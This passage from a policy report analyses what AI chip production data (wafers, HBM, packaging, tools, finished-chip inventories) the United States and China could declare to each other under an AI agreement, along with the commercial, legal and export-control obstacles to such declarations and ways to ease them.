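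| Finished AI chips | Chips by model, owner and country, including unsold stock | An opening inventory, then monthly figures filed each quarter | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and other designers | How much computing power the United States has |

Monthly figures matter because production takes time. Epoch AI assumes that memory enters the packaging line about eight weeks before the finished chip ships, so two-thirds of the memory in one quarter's chips entered packaging the quarter before. It estimates that the HBM market grew by about 18% in the last quarter of 2025. If the amount of memory entering packaging grew at the same rate, an inspector who compared that quarter's memory with the same quarter's chips would find about 10% of the memory apparently missing, even if everyone had told the truth.

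### Advanced wafers

The capacity figure TSMC already publishes is of little use for counting AI chips because it also covers chips for cars and televisions. TSMC says its plants could process more than 17 million wafers in 2025 (converted to the standard 12-inch size). Even the number of plants depends on the definition. The company's website lists six of its largest type of plant in Taiwan, while the annual report lists four, possibly because the website includes the two newest sites.

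Revenue gives a better estimate of output. Chang, Chao and Huang report for Focus Taiwan that TSMC's 3-nanometre process brought in 28% of sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, its 5-nanometre process 35% and its 7-nanometre process 14%. Epoch AI divides this revenue by likely wafer prices. For the 3-nanometre process, $8.01 billion at $20,000 a wafer gives about 400,000 wafers in the quarter. Epoch AI's full price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000.

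China could check a declaration from TSMC against the company's audited accounts. A false declaration would have to be consistent with the revenue TSMC reports to investors in Taipei and New York. The United States has no equally good check on Huawei, which is privately held and does not report its chip revenue in comparable detail. The same declaration form would therefore give China somewhat better assurance than it would give the United States.

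Samsung's and Intel's capacity is harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has between 85% and 95% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below. It estimates that TSMC made about 976,000 such wafers in the last quarter of 2025, so everyone else together would have made between 51,000 and 172,000. That range spans about 121,000 wafers, which is more than the four big American designers used for AI chips, an average of about 86,000 a quarter.

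The main weakness of counting wafers is that a small understatement could hide a large number of AI chips. The four designers used only about 10% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, roughly 345,000 of 3.4 million. If TSMC understated its total by 5%, it could hide 170,000 wafers, enough to increase the supply of AI processors by half. Inspectors would have to check what was on the wafers as well as count them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspections to establish the number and type of chips a plant makes, with continuous monitoring if periodic visits are not enough.

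The figures also go out of date quickly. TSMC's revenue rose 12% from the previous quarter to $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's call with investors. TSMC gave higher use of its capacity as one reason for its better profit margin, but that doesn't show how much of its capacity was in use.

### Memory and packaging

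HBM and advanced packaging are more useful to count than advanced wafers, because AI chips use most of the supply. If the four American designers had bought all the HBM they did not already use in 2025, they could have made only about 11% more chips. With the remaining CoWoS capacity, they could have packaged about 15% more, but there were enough advanced wafers for about ten times as many chips.

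A declaration that covered only the stage currently limiting production would need revising fairly soon, because that stage changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the main limit later in 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

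The memory companies disclose some of their HBM revenue, but not consistently. SK Hynix said HBM, a type of DRAM, made up about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Epoch AI combines such statements with estimates of each company's market share to estimate total quarterly HBM revenue, but considers its annual figures more reliable than its quarterly ones.

Revenue is also a poor guide to quantity when prices differ by generation. The 7 million older stacks that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 sold for about $200 each. At that price, the $11.2 billion market of late 2025 would have been 56 million stacks, but at $400 it would have been 28 million. A declaration in gigabytes would avoid this problem and account for differences in stack size.

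TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports, which put CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from the consultancy newsletter techsoda, forecasts 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. If each wafer holds about 15 large packages, the lowest and highest of these 2026 figures differ by 750,000 AI chips a month. Declaring packaging capacity would probably add more to what outsiders know than declaring any other item.

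Inspectors could compare components with finished chips, as they could in China. For example, memory makers might declare that they delivered 400 million gigabytes in a quarter, while chip designers declare 1 million Nvidia B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each. Those chips would account for 288 million gigabytes. The other 112 million would be enough for nearly 390,000 more B300s, so the inspectors would ask where that memory went.

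The check works best when the memory maker and the packager are different companies, because both then keep records of each delivery. Samsung makes processors and HBM and does advanced packaging, so it could in principle produce a whole AI chip without buying a major component. Inspectors should probably spend more time at Samsung than its share of AI chips would suggest. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes would help too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts them among six largely independent layers of verification.

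### Tools and new plants

ASML reports how many EUV lithography machines it sells and roughly which regions they go to, but it does not normally publish a list of the plants that receive them. The Dutch government knows more, because exporting an EUV machine requires a licence. Records of deliveries to each plant would help check a chipmaker's claimed capacity, since a plant's machines limit how many fine patterns it can print. Inspectors could compare ASML's delivery records with the machines on the factory floor.

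Companies announce most new plants long before they open, partly to impress investors and partly because a chip plant is hard to hide. TSMC says it is expanding its 2-nanometre sites in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung and its packaging sites in Chiayi and Tainan, and has started building a 1.4-nanometre plant in Taichung. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* tracks the 2-nanometre plants phase by phase and reports that TSMC aims to have five facilities in production within the first year. TSMC also plans to invest $165 billion in the United States and build six advanced wafer plants in Arizona, according to Manufacturing Dive.

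Announcements of new plants seldom give the number of wafers a plant will process each month or how many will be for AI. Satellite photographs could confirm that a building exists, and electricity use could suggest when it starts working. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both among the ways to confirm that a plant has shut down, and they should work about as well for one that is opening.

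China would care about new plants because they last longer than the chips they make. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its executive council cap total annual production of AI chips, so that no country could build up spare capacity and then quickly break out of the agreement. According to notes on the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a plant can keep making new ones for many. A particular worry in the notes is that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. That concern applies to any member, but Chinese officials could reasonably worry about the United States, which plans to add a lot of capacity at home.

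### Where the finished chips go

In addition to production figures, China would need an opening inventory to know how many chips the United States already has, and then a record of where each batch went to know how many of the new ones it keeps.

Researchers have made some progress using public information. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them.

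Buyers rarely say how many chips they have. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy about 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, but did not later confirm whether it had. Nvidia discloses that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not each one's share. It also sells many chips through server manufacturers, so the invoice may go first to a factory in Taiwan. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate each company's purchases from analysts' reports and capital spending, and its figures do not explicitly include chips smuggled into mainland China.

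Unsold chips can be a large part of the total. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. Earlier that year, export restrictions had left it with another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a weaker chip designed for China. If the declaration covered only sales, Nvidia could have held all of these chips without having to declare them, and later sold them to an American data centre.

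A site's electricity use is a rough check on whether the declared chips are there. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt data centre with about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, or one kilowatt each. If a company declared chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s at one site, the site should draw about 100 megawatts when busy. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones.

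The chips could also report their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Nvidia had built technology to verify where a chip is, and in March 2026 a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which has a similar aim. Congress wants to know whether exported chips have ended up in China, but China would mostly want to know about chips that never leave the United States, which export rules don't cover.

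A chip's owner may also not be its user, since AI companies rent a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates use by five leading developers from their statements about power capacity, financial filings and analysts' reports. An agreement that limited training runs would eventually need information about who uses the chips, but that belongs in the monitoring of data centres, and a production declaration need only give the owner and the country.

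### What is already public

| Item | Public | Probably known to some governments | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | TSMC's total capacity and its revenue by process | Part of what foundries report to BIS | Capacity and starts by process at each plant |
| HBM | Some revenue figures | Export quantities | Gigabytes by generation; full capacity |
| Advanced packaging | Most of the sites | Little | TSMC's capacity and output |
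| Critical tools | ASML's total sales of EUV machines | Where the EUV machines went | Which tools each plant is running |
| Plants under construction | Most sites, processes and rough opening dates | Plans submitted with requests for subsidies | Exact planned capacity |
| Finished AI chips | Estimates of totals; a few company statements | Licensed exports | Most domestic sales, by customer |

The second column is the least certain because governments do not publish lists of what they know. The Commerce Department asked chipmakers about their output and stocks in 2021, but answers from five years ago would not show what the companies can make now. Sales within the United States need no export licence, so the American government may not have a full count of the AI chips in the country.

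### A minimum declaration and a fuller one

A minimum declaration could cover finished AI chips by model and destination, finished packages, and gigabytes of HBM. Each figure limits what the others could be, and together they cover the stages where AI chips take up nearly all the capacity. Along with an opening inventory, they would give China a fairly good idea of how much computing power American companies were adding.

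The minimum declaration would miss AI chips that use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Huawei already makes one with slower memory, and an American company that wanted to avoid the count could do something similar. The minimum declaration would also give China little warning of an expansion in capacity. A fuller declaration would add advanced wafers, tools and plants under construction, but it would involve many more companies and cover much production unrelated to AI.

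Starting with the minimum has some historical support. Baker notes that all the strongest systems of nuclear verification followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more to both. An early declaration would also let companies learn how much disclosure hurts them in practice.

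The minimum declaration depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) output, the figure China would least like to disclose in return. HBM output is the best check on American chip figures, but China's own figure would show the United States how close its export controls on memory were to working. If China left HBM out, American negotiators would presumably want to do the same, and each side would lose its best check on the other. The negotiators could instead let China declare less than the United States, but they would have to persuade Congress.

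### What the companies could leave out

Manufacturing recipes are the easiest thing to leave out of a declaration. An inspector does not need to know the temperature or the mixture of gases to work out how many wafers a machine can process in a day. Without the recipes, inspectors might not foresee an improvement that let the same machines produce more, though they would see the higher output once it began.

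The companies would not need to declare prices if they declared quantities, because analysts use prices only to estimate the unpublished quantities. Leaving out prices would not keep average prices secret, however. If TSMC declared that it had shipped 385,000 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, anyone could divide its published revenue from those wafers by that number and get about $20,800 a wafer.

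Customer names are more useful to inspectors, who need to match TSMC's output with what Nvidia or Google says it received. Inspectors could do most of this matching with a permanent code for each customer. TSMC already uses codes in its annual report, where "Customer A" accounted for 19% of revenue in 2025 and "Customer B" for 17%. Outsiders can usually guess who the largest customers are, so the codes would mainly protect small ones, including any that design chips for the military. But a small customer could be a front for someone else, and inspectors who saw only a code would have trouble finding out.

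Each product's yield would be the most serious omission. Epoch AI says that between 50% and 85% of dies on advanced wafers typically work. If a plant declares 100,000 wafers with 60 dies each, it could have between 3 million and 5.1 million working processors. Yield matters in packaging too, because when a package fails, its memory is usually lost. In the B300 example, a 5% failure rate would reduce the number of additional chips the unexplained memory could supply from nearly 390,000 to about 320,000.

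The companies could declare good dies instead of wafers, which would give inspectors the number they need without revealing the yield. A dishonest plant might then record working dies as scrap and sell them secretly. To guard against this, inspectors could test a sample of the rejected dies and watch the plant destroy the rest. They would have to be careful about counting the rejects, because that number, together with the declared good dies, would reveal the yield.

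## What those declarations would expose, and who could order them

The American side's declarations would go to China, which has export controls of its own. China processes about 91% of the world's rare earths, according to S&P Global's *Rheinmetall downplays impact of China's rare earth export curbs* (2026). These metals go into strong magnets and some chipmaking materials, and Beijing has restricted their export since 2025. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States therefore have some of the same reasons as Chinese foundries not to disclose their supplies.

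### China's controls on chipmaking materials

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and many products containing them. Chipmaking machines use several of these elements. Dysprosium and terbium help the magnets in precision motors keep their strength when hot, and yttrium compounds protect the inside of etching machines.

In October 2025 China extended its controls to goods made abroad, much as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require foreign companies to get China's permission to export certain magnets, coating materials and parts if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. A German company selling a $10,000 motor to a Dutch toolmaker would need a licence if the motor contained $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium.

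Under the notice, the ministry would decide case by case on exports used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for either. It would do the same for exports for AI research with potential military uses. The 256-layer threshold fits flash storage but not high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks no more than about 16 dies. Exporters would still have needed licences to supply HBM plants with the listed goods, but the drafters do not seem to have been thinking about the memory that limits AI chips.

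China suspended the October rules a month later, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Most of its controls now depend on a trade truce that the two governments are extending a couple of months at a time.

| Chinese control | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing since April 2025 | Seven rare earths and products containing them | In force |
| Rules of October 2025 | More rare earths, and foreign goods containing Chinese ones | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
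| American ban of December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Military ban of December 2024 | Dual-use goods for the US military | In force |

The January dates come from *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Xinhua, 2026). *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026) confirms that the military ban remains. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that the United States also extended some of its own measures in November, including the pause on its affiliates rule.

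The truce has not restored normal trade. After the September summit in Washington, the White House said the two sides were still working to return rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China has also kept using its controls against American allies. In July 2026 it put 14 European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, on an export control list.

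### What buyers already tell Beijing

A company that needs Chinese rare earths often has to describe its business to the Chinese government. ThePrint's *For rare earth trade, German firms are handing over secrets*, a Bloomberg report from October 2025, says the licence forms call for photographs showing where the mineral sits in the product, manufacturing diagrams and customer details. Some forms also call for annual production over the past three years and projections for the next three. A licence lasts six months, after which the company has to apply again.

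The Tribune's *China demands sensitive business data for rare earth exports, raising global concern* reports similar complaints from Western businesses in June 2025. Chinese magnet producers must also report their trade volumes and customers' names to a national tracking system, according to TrendForce. In April 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) still advised clients that Chinese suppliers depended on their European customers for accurate details of who would use the goods and how.

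Companies answer Beijing's questions because they have little choice. When 22 European companies were surveyed in September 2025, China had approved only 19 of their 141 applications, and the companies expected 46 production stoppages that month. The German economy ministry, which had no magnets to withhold, sent companies its own questionnaire to find out what they were telling Beijing and got no replies.

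Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the China-focused think tank MERICS, told Bloomberg that the information could "lock in dominance for Chinese companies". It could also show which firms have a single Chinese supplier or small stockpiles. These are fears about what Beijing might do, and Bloomberg describes no case in which officials used a company's own application to target it. Still, Washington could hardly dismiss these fears while asking China to trust it with much the same information.

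### Which declared facts would help Beijing

As with spare parts in Chinese plants, the most useful fact for an official planning a restriction would be how long a company's stocks would last. A toolmaker with enough special magnets for three months could keep producing through a two-month delay in its licence, but would have to stop during a six-month one.

Companies facing a cut-off prefer to be vague about how long their stocks would last. In October 2025, ASML's finance chief said careful planning and long production cycles would let the company absorb a temporary disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. The statement reassured investors without revealing to Beijing how many months a cut-off would have to last to hurt the company. In Taiwan, the size of stocks is also militarily sensitive, because disclosing it would show how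 long the chip plants could run during a blockade.

Delivery schedules for tools would help Beijing time its export restrictions. If it knew that a new plant expected 40 etching machines in the spring, it could delay the toolmaker's rare earth licence over the winter. A breakdown by plant would reveal any site that does an unusually large share of one step, such as packaging. Beijing could then look for a Chinese material that the site depends on.

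Knowing total output would help Beijing much less, because an exact number of gigabytes would not show which material to withhold. The American side could therefore declare its output of chips, packages and memory without revealing much about its dependence on China, as long as it left out stocks of materials and parts.

Those figures would be more useful to commercial rivals. If SK Hynix declared that it could make 100 million gigabytes of HBM in a quarter but had made 80 million, its customers would know that a fifth of its capacity was idle and would ask for lower prices. Manufacturers have little idle capacity while memory is scarce, so the harm would be greatest after the shortage ended. Expansion plans could help a competitor at any time, since it could build first or decide not to build.

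CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is central to the government's plans for chips, so anything that helps it catch up with its rival SK Hynix also helps the Chinese state. The Korean companies would want a promise that officials in Beijing would not pass their figures on to CXMT, but it would be hard to check whether the officials kept it.

### The questionnaire of 2021

The closest thing to a trial of allied chip declarations took place in 2021, when a chip shortage was stopping car factories. BIS published 26 questions on 24 September to find the bottlenecks and any hoarding. Half were for companies that make or supply chips and half for those that buy them, and answers were due by 8 November.

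The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked each chipmaker for:

- the processes it could run, and its sales from 2019 to 2021 by intended use
- the products with the largest backlog of orders, and where it made and packaged them
- the three largest customers for each of those products, with their shares of its sales
- production times for each stage, and the reasons for any delay
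- stocks of finished, unfinished and incoming products, in days
- any spare capacity, why it was idle, and any plans to expand

In these questions, BIS asked about customers in detail but about capacity only in general terms, and never asked how many wafers a plant could process in a month. For a capacity declaration, inspectors counting AI chips would need precise capacity figures, but codes would probably be enough to identify most customers.

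Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had spent months trying to learn how companies allocated their chips, and many had refused to say. The request was voluntary, but before the questionnaire came out she warned companies that she might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president wide powers over industry in a crisis. "I don't want to have to do anything compulsory", she said, but companies that did not comply would "leave me no choice". Leonard (2021), in *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data*, noted that it was unclear how she could use the law to get the data.

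### Resistance from friends

South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, expressed "grave concerns" to his American counterpart in Paris on 5 October. *Korea backs Samsung, SK over US moves for defense law* (Kim, 2021) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix feared customers could bargain harder over prices if they knew the companies' inventories and production plans. The companies also feared that their answers might help Intel, which Washington wanted to make a stronger rival to the Asian foundries.

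Memory makers thought they had more to lose than foundries. A foundry makes each chip for one customer, while a memory company sells the same design to many, so a buyer who learned the memory company's inventory and prices could easily go elsewhere. An unnamed source gave this explanation in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021). A declaration of AI chips would rely heavily on these memory companies.

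In Taiwan, TSMC said it would "never provide our confidential client information" (Caixin Global, *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information*, 2021). Verdict reported that some of its local investors asked a court in Hsinchu for an injunction confirming TSMC's right to refuse the U.S. request. Taiwan's government promised to help companies that received "unreasonable requests" (Euronews, 2021), but the economy minister later said her ministry would not intervene in how they answered (Taipei Times, *TSMC answers US chip supply chain request*).

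American companies objected too. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), whose members account for 98% of the American industry by revenue, told BIS that contracts often obliged chipmakers to protect their customers' identities. It said that disclosing production levels "could be extremely damaging". The association also complained that BIS had not explained how it would use the answers, and worried that the government might start deciding who got chips.

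China objected most loudly, although the questionnaire was not addressed to any mainland company. TSMC and Samsung both had Chinese customers and plants in China. Global Times' *Chipmakers risk violating Chinese laws over US' hegemonic data request* (2021) argued that the answers would give Washington a glimpse of the mainland's technology and production capacity, and warned chipmakers that they risked breaking Chinese law. Shen and Pan's *US-China tech war* quotes Xinhua's accusation that the United States wanted "to use chips to restrain China".

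The technology analyst Xiang Ligang wrote that the data could help the United States "accurately strike" Chinese companies that ordered advanced chips abroad. But he thought Washington would not learn how China's own chipmakers were progressing, the South China Morning Post reported. Other analysts saw little danger. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC's compliance*, Gary Ng of the investment bank Natixis said the real worry was a regular demand for more sensitive information, which he thought unlikely. A requirement to declare capacity every quarter would be such a demand.

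Eleven months after the deadline, BIS announced sweeping controls on chip exports to China. There is no public evidence that it used the answers to write them, and its main worry in 2021 seems to have been cars. But a Chinese official looking back could easily conclude that Xinhua had been right.

### What the companies handed over

Raimondo told Bloomberg that day that every major chipmaker had promised to comply by the deadline, and she repeated her threat. According to Caixin Global (2021), however, TSMC filed two restricted documents and a public form that left out its customers, stocks and main bottlenecks. The form included a sales forecast for the year, similar to one TSMC had given investors the month before. ASE, the Taiwanese packaging company, left most of its public form blank and attached a confidential data sheet.

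Samsung and SK Hynix also withheld customer information, after talks with the Commerce Department. SK Hynix found a reasonable compromise by breaking its figures down by type of customer, such as makers of PCs or servers, without naming any customers (Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Emphasizes Memory Supply Stability in the US*). Daum's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* reports that Washington relented when the companies resisted.

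The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* counts more than 150 responses and praises their quality, but publishes very little of what they contained. Buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021, while median demand for those chips rose by as much as 17%. The department listed the older processes with the worst shortages and concluded that the main bottleneck was wafer capacity. It gave no figures for individual companies or plants, and said it was still pursuing companies whose answers lacked detail.

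The companies withheld customer names, and sometimes much other information, even though Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, the information concerned a shortage that everybody wanted to end, and Washington had threatened to use the law. This is discouraging for anyone who wants allied companies to make declarations to China.

The 2021 trial may make the companies look more secretive than they were, because outsiders cannot see the confidential files. TSMC's might have included its inventories and bottlenecks. BIS also accepted most answers without sending anyone to check them. A company that sent Washington a spreadsheet in 2021 might be much less willing to let inspectors verify its figures in 2027, particularly if some of the inspectors were Chinese.

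### Who could order disclosure to China

The US government can probably force companies in the United States to tell it what they make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveys whole industries under the Defense Production Act, and its *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* covered American microelectronics, from materials to end uses. Passing the answers to Beijing would be harder. BIS says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* about the survey that it will release data only in aggregate, unless the president or certain officials decide that withholding it would be contrary to national security.

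A president could argue that an AI agreement met this condition, but companies would probably sue, and the next president might disagree. A new law would be safer. In 1998, Congress passed a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. It requires companies to report on their chemical plants and lets the government send confidential business information to the treaty's inspectorate and other members, including China. American law therefore already allows company secrets to reach Beijing through a treaty, although chemical plants mattered much less to the rivalry between the two countries than AI chips do.

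South Korea protects "national core technologies", which include some memory designs and manufacturing processes. Companies need government approval to transfer some of these abroad and must at least report the transfer of others. Although an output figure is not a design, officials have interpreted the term broadly. In 2018, former workers who had fallen ill sought safety reports on Samsung's chip plants. The industry ministry decided that the reports contained core technology, partly because an expert could infer it from the layout of the plants and the chemicals they used. An inspector's report on an HBM line would contain at least as much information of this kind.

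Taiwan tightened its national security law in 2022. Anyone who steals or leaks trade secrets about listed technologies for the benefit of mainland China or another foreign power can go to prison for up to 12 years. The list includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below. The New York Times (2025) reported last December that Taiwan had invoked the law to protect TSMC's secrets. A TSMC manager would want clear legal authority before giving a Chinese inspector the yield of a 3-nanometre line.

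The Dutch and Japanese governments would mainly have to deal with toolmakers. The governments' export licensing records would help inspectors, but they were collected for another purpose. The machines' buyers are mostly Taiwanese, Korean and American companies, which would expect a say in how the records are used. Japan's economic security law of 2022 lets ministers ask chip companies about their supplies, but most companies need only make an effort to answer. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission demand figures on capacity once governments have declared a supply crisis.

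A slow shift towards an AI treaty is not that kind of crisis. In all these countries, the government can get a good deal of information for its own use but would need new legislation to share it with China. The legislation would also have to set penalties for false answers, since the declarations would be of little use if companies could safely falsify them.

### Taiwan's signature

Taiwan has the most important plants, but Beijing would object to the island's government signing a treaty as a state. Beijing might propose including TSMC's output in China's declaration, which Taipei and Washington would refuse.

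Nuclear inspections offer a way around this. The IAEA stopped recognising Taiwan's government in 1971, but its inspectors have kept visiting the island's nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States. Beijing has tolerated the arrangement for half a century, no doubt partly because it does not want Taiwan to have a bomb. It would also have a reason to tolerate chip inspections, since it very much wants to know what TSMC produces. Taipei's consent might be harder to get than Beijing's.

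Between 2008 and 2015, Taiwan and China also signed more than 20 agreements, on subjects such as trade and flights, through two nominally private foundations. Beijing cut off that channel in 2016, after Taiwan elected a president it distrusted. A chip agreement that relied on the foundations could collapse after any Taiwanese election. An election would be less likely to disrupt an international inspectorate that dealt directly with TSMC, though Taiwan's legislature would still have to authorise the company to talk to the inspectors.

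### Washington's leverage over allied companies

The United States could pressure companies in allied countries without waiting for those countries' parliaments to act. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all have plants in China that need American tools, parts and servicing. In 2023 the Biden administration expanded the validated end-user programme so that a few foreign chipmakers could supply their Chinese plants with most American goods without individual licences.

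The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this on 29 August 2025 and gave the companies 120 days to obtain licences. Its *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) says BIS would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but nothing to expand capacity or upgrade technology. BIS presented the change as fair to American companies, none of which had the privilege.

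Around the end of 2025, Washington approved a year of shipments for the Samsung and SK Hynix plants, and TSMC said it had received an annual licence for its plant in Nanjing. This was a relief to the companies, but it left them in a weaker position than before, because their old permission stood until BIS revoked it, while an annual licence lapses unless BIS renews it. To apply for one, a company also has to tell BIS what its plant will need.

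An American official could therefore make next year's licence depend on a capacity declaration. BIS did something similar when it threatened to put Chinese companies on the Entity List unless Beijing allowed end-use checks, and the threat worked. A similar threat would probably get Samsung to at least file a declaration.

Washington's leverage is strongest over the companies' plants in China, which mostly make ordinary memory and older logic chips, while the plants that matter for AI are in South Korea and Taiwan. Washington could threaten to use the foreign direct product rule against those, but cutting off supplies to TSMC would deprive Nvidia of its processors. Everybody involved knows this, so the threat is not very credible.

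Beijing can also put pressure on the same companies. When Washington urged Seoul to tighten its chip controls in 2024, South Korean officials worried about Chinese penalties because Samsung and SK Hynix had plants in China, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025, a Dutch minister used a 1952 law to take control of the main decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The minister suspended the order within two months.

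Washington and Beijing would, for once, be pushing companies in allied countries in the same direction if they agreed on a mutual declaration. Refusing would be difficult, but Seoul and Taipei would feel that two larger powers had bargained away their companies' secrets. They would have good reason to ask for something in return, and could sensibly start with the annual licences. BIS could offer Samsung and SK Hynix several years of guaranteed supplies for their existing Chinese plants in exchange for accurate figures on the HBM they make at home.

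## Terms under which both regimes could operate

The argument against declarations rests on four claims. A declaration gives the sanctioning state new information, that information improves its export controls, the sanctioning state cannot credibly promise to ignore it, and the declaring state therefore lies or refuses to declare. Each of the seven remedies below would make at least one of these claims false.

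We can compare them using the earlier example of a country limited by its memory supply. Suppose China's plants finish 125,000 AI chips a month (the figures are invented). They have just enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for that number, at eight stacks a chip, but enough packaging for 180,000 chips and enough processor dies for 240,000. If China cheats, it declares 100,000 chips a month and hides the other 25,000, or 300,000 a year.

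### Use limits

A use limit is a treaty promise to use declared information only to check compliance, never to design sanctions. It is aimed at the third premise. Under such a limit, China would declare everything, and the inspectors would have the best possible check on its total.

China might never detect a breach. If BIS restricted a supplier of HBM equipment three months after reading in China's disclosures that the country was short of memory, it could truthfully say that private analysts had long been writing about the shortage.

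The more obscure a restricted item is, the more China could infer from the restriction. Suppose China thinks Washington is equally likely to be keeping or breaking the promise. If an honest BIS would have a 30% chance of restricting HBM equipment in a given year, and a cheating one a 60% chance, a new restriction would raise China's estimate of the probability of a breach from 50% to 67%. If the chances for an obscure vacuum pump were 1% and 20% respectively, a restriction on the pump would raise that estimate to 95%. A use limit therefore best protects obscure facts, which are the ones China has most reason to hide. BIS could disguise a breach by restricting every kind of vacuum pump, but that would cost American companies more sales.

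Daley has little faith in promises of restraint by themselves, writing that "trust the inspector is not a security architecture". Washington could make a promise not to base export controls on China's declarations more believable by keeping the officials who read them out of export-control work. It could also record what it already knows before opening a declaration, and give that record to an arbitrator. If China later complained about a restriction, the arbitrator could check whether the reason for it was in the record. This would expose some American intelligence to the arbitrator, so Washington would probably agree to it only for serious disputes.

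### A standstill on new controls

A standstill is a promise not to add or tighten controls for an agreed time. It is easier to police than a use limit, because a new control appears in the Federal Register with a date. During a standstill, American officials could learn that memory was China's weak point but could not respond by adding or tightening controls, so the second premise would be false for that time.

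The United States and China have been running a rough trial of this since November 2025. When BIS issued its affiliates rule that September, Beijing called it "extremely egregious" and retaliated with its own controls on rare earths, according to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*. Each side then suspended its measure for a year. The American rule would return automatically unless BIS extended the pause, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the end of the Chinese suspension. Each government could therefore restore its measure if the other broke the deal.

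For a while, Washington also held back on other controls. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration had not acted, to avoid friction with Beijing. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (Qi, 2026) relays a June 2026 Reuters report that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than ten years. This is fairly good evidence that a government can know whom it wants to restrict and still delay restricting them.

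The restraint did not last, and by October 2026 China's commerce ministry was protesting against American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to the headline of Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). On 9 November both governments extended their suspensions by two months, and a week later the United States issued the remote-access rule.

The named measures stayed suspended throughout, but the general restraint broke down. One reason may be that nobody had written down what the restraint covered. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* noted in November 2025 that the two sides had released no official joint text, although their separate accounts mostly agreed. Outsiders therefore can't check China's complaint about the remote-access rule against a joint text. A standstill meant to protect declarations would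 need a published list of what counts as a new or tighter control.

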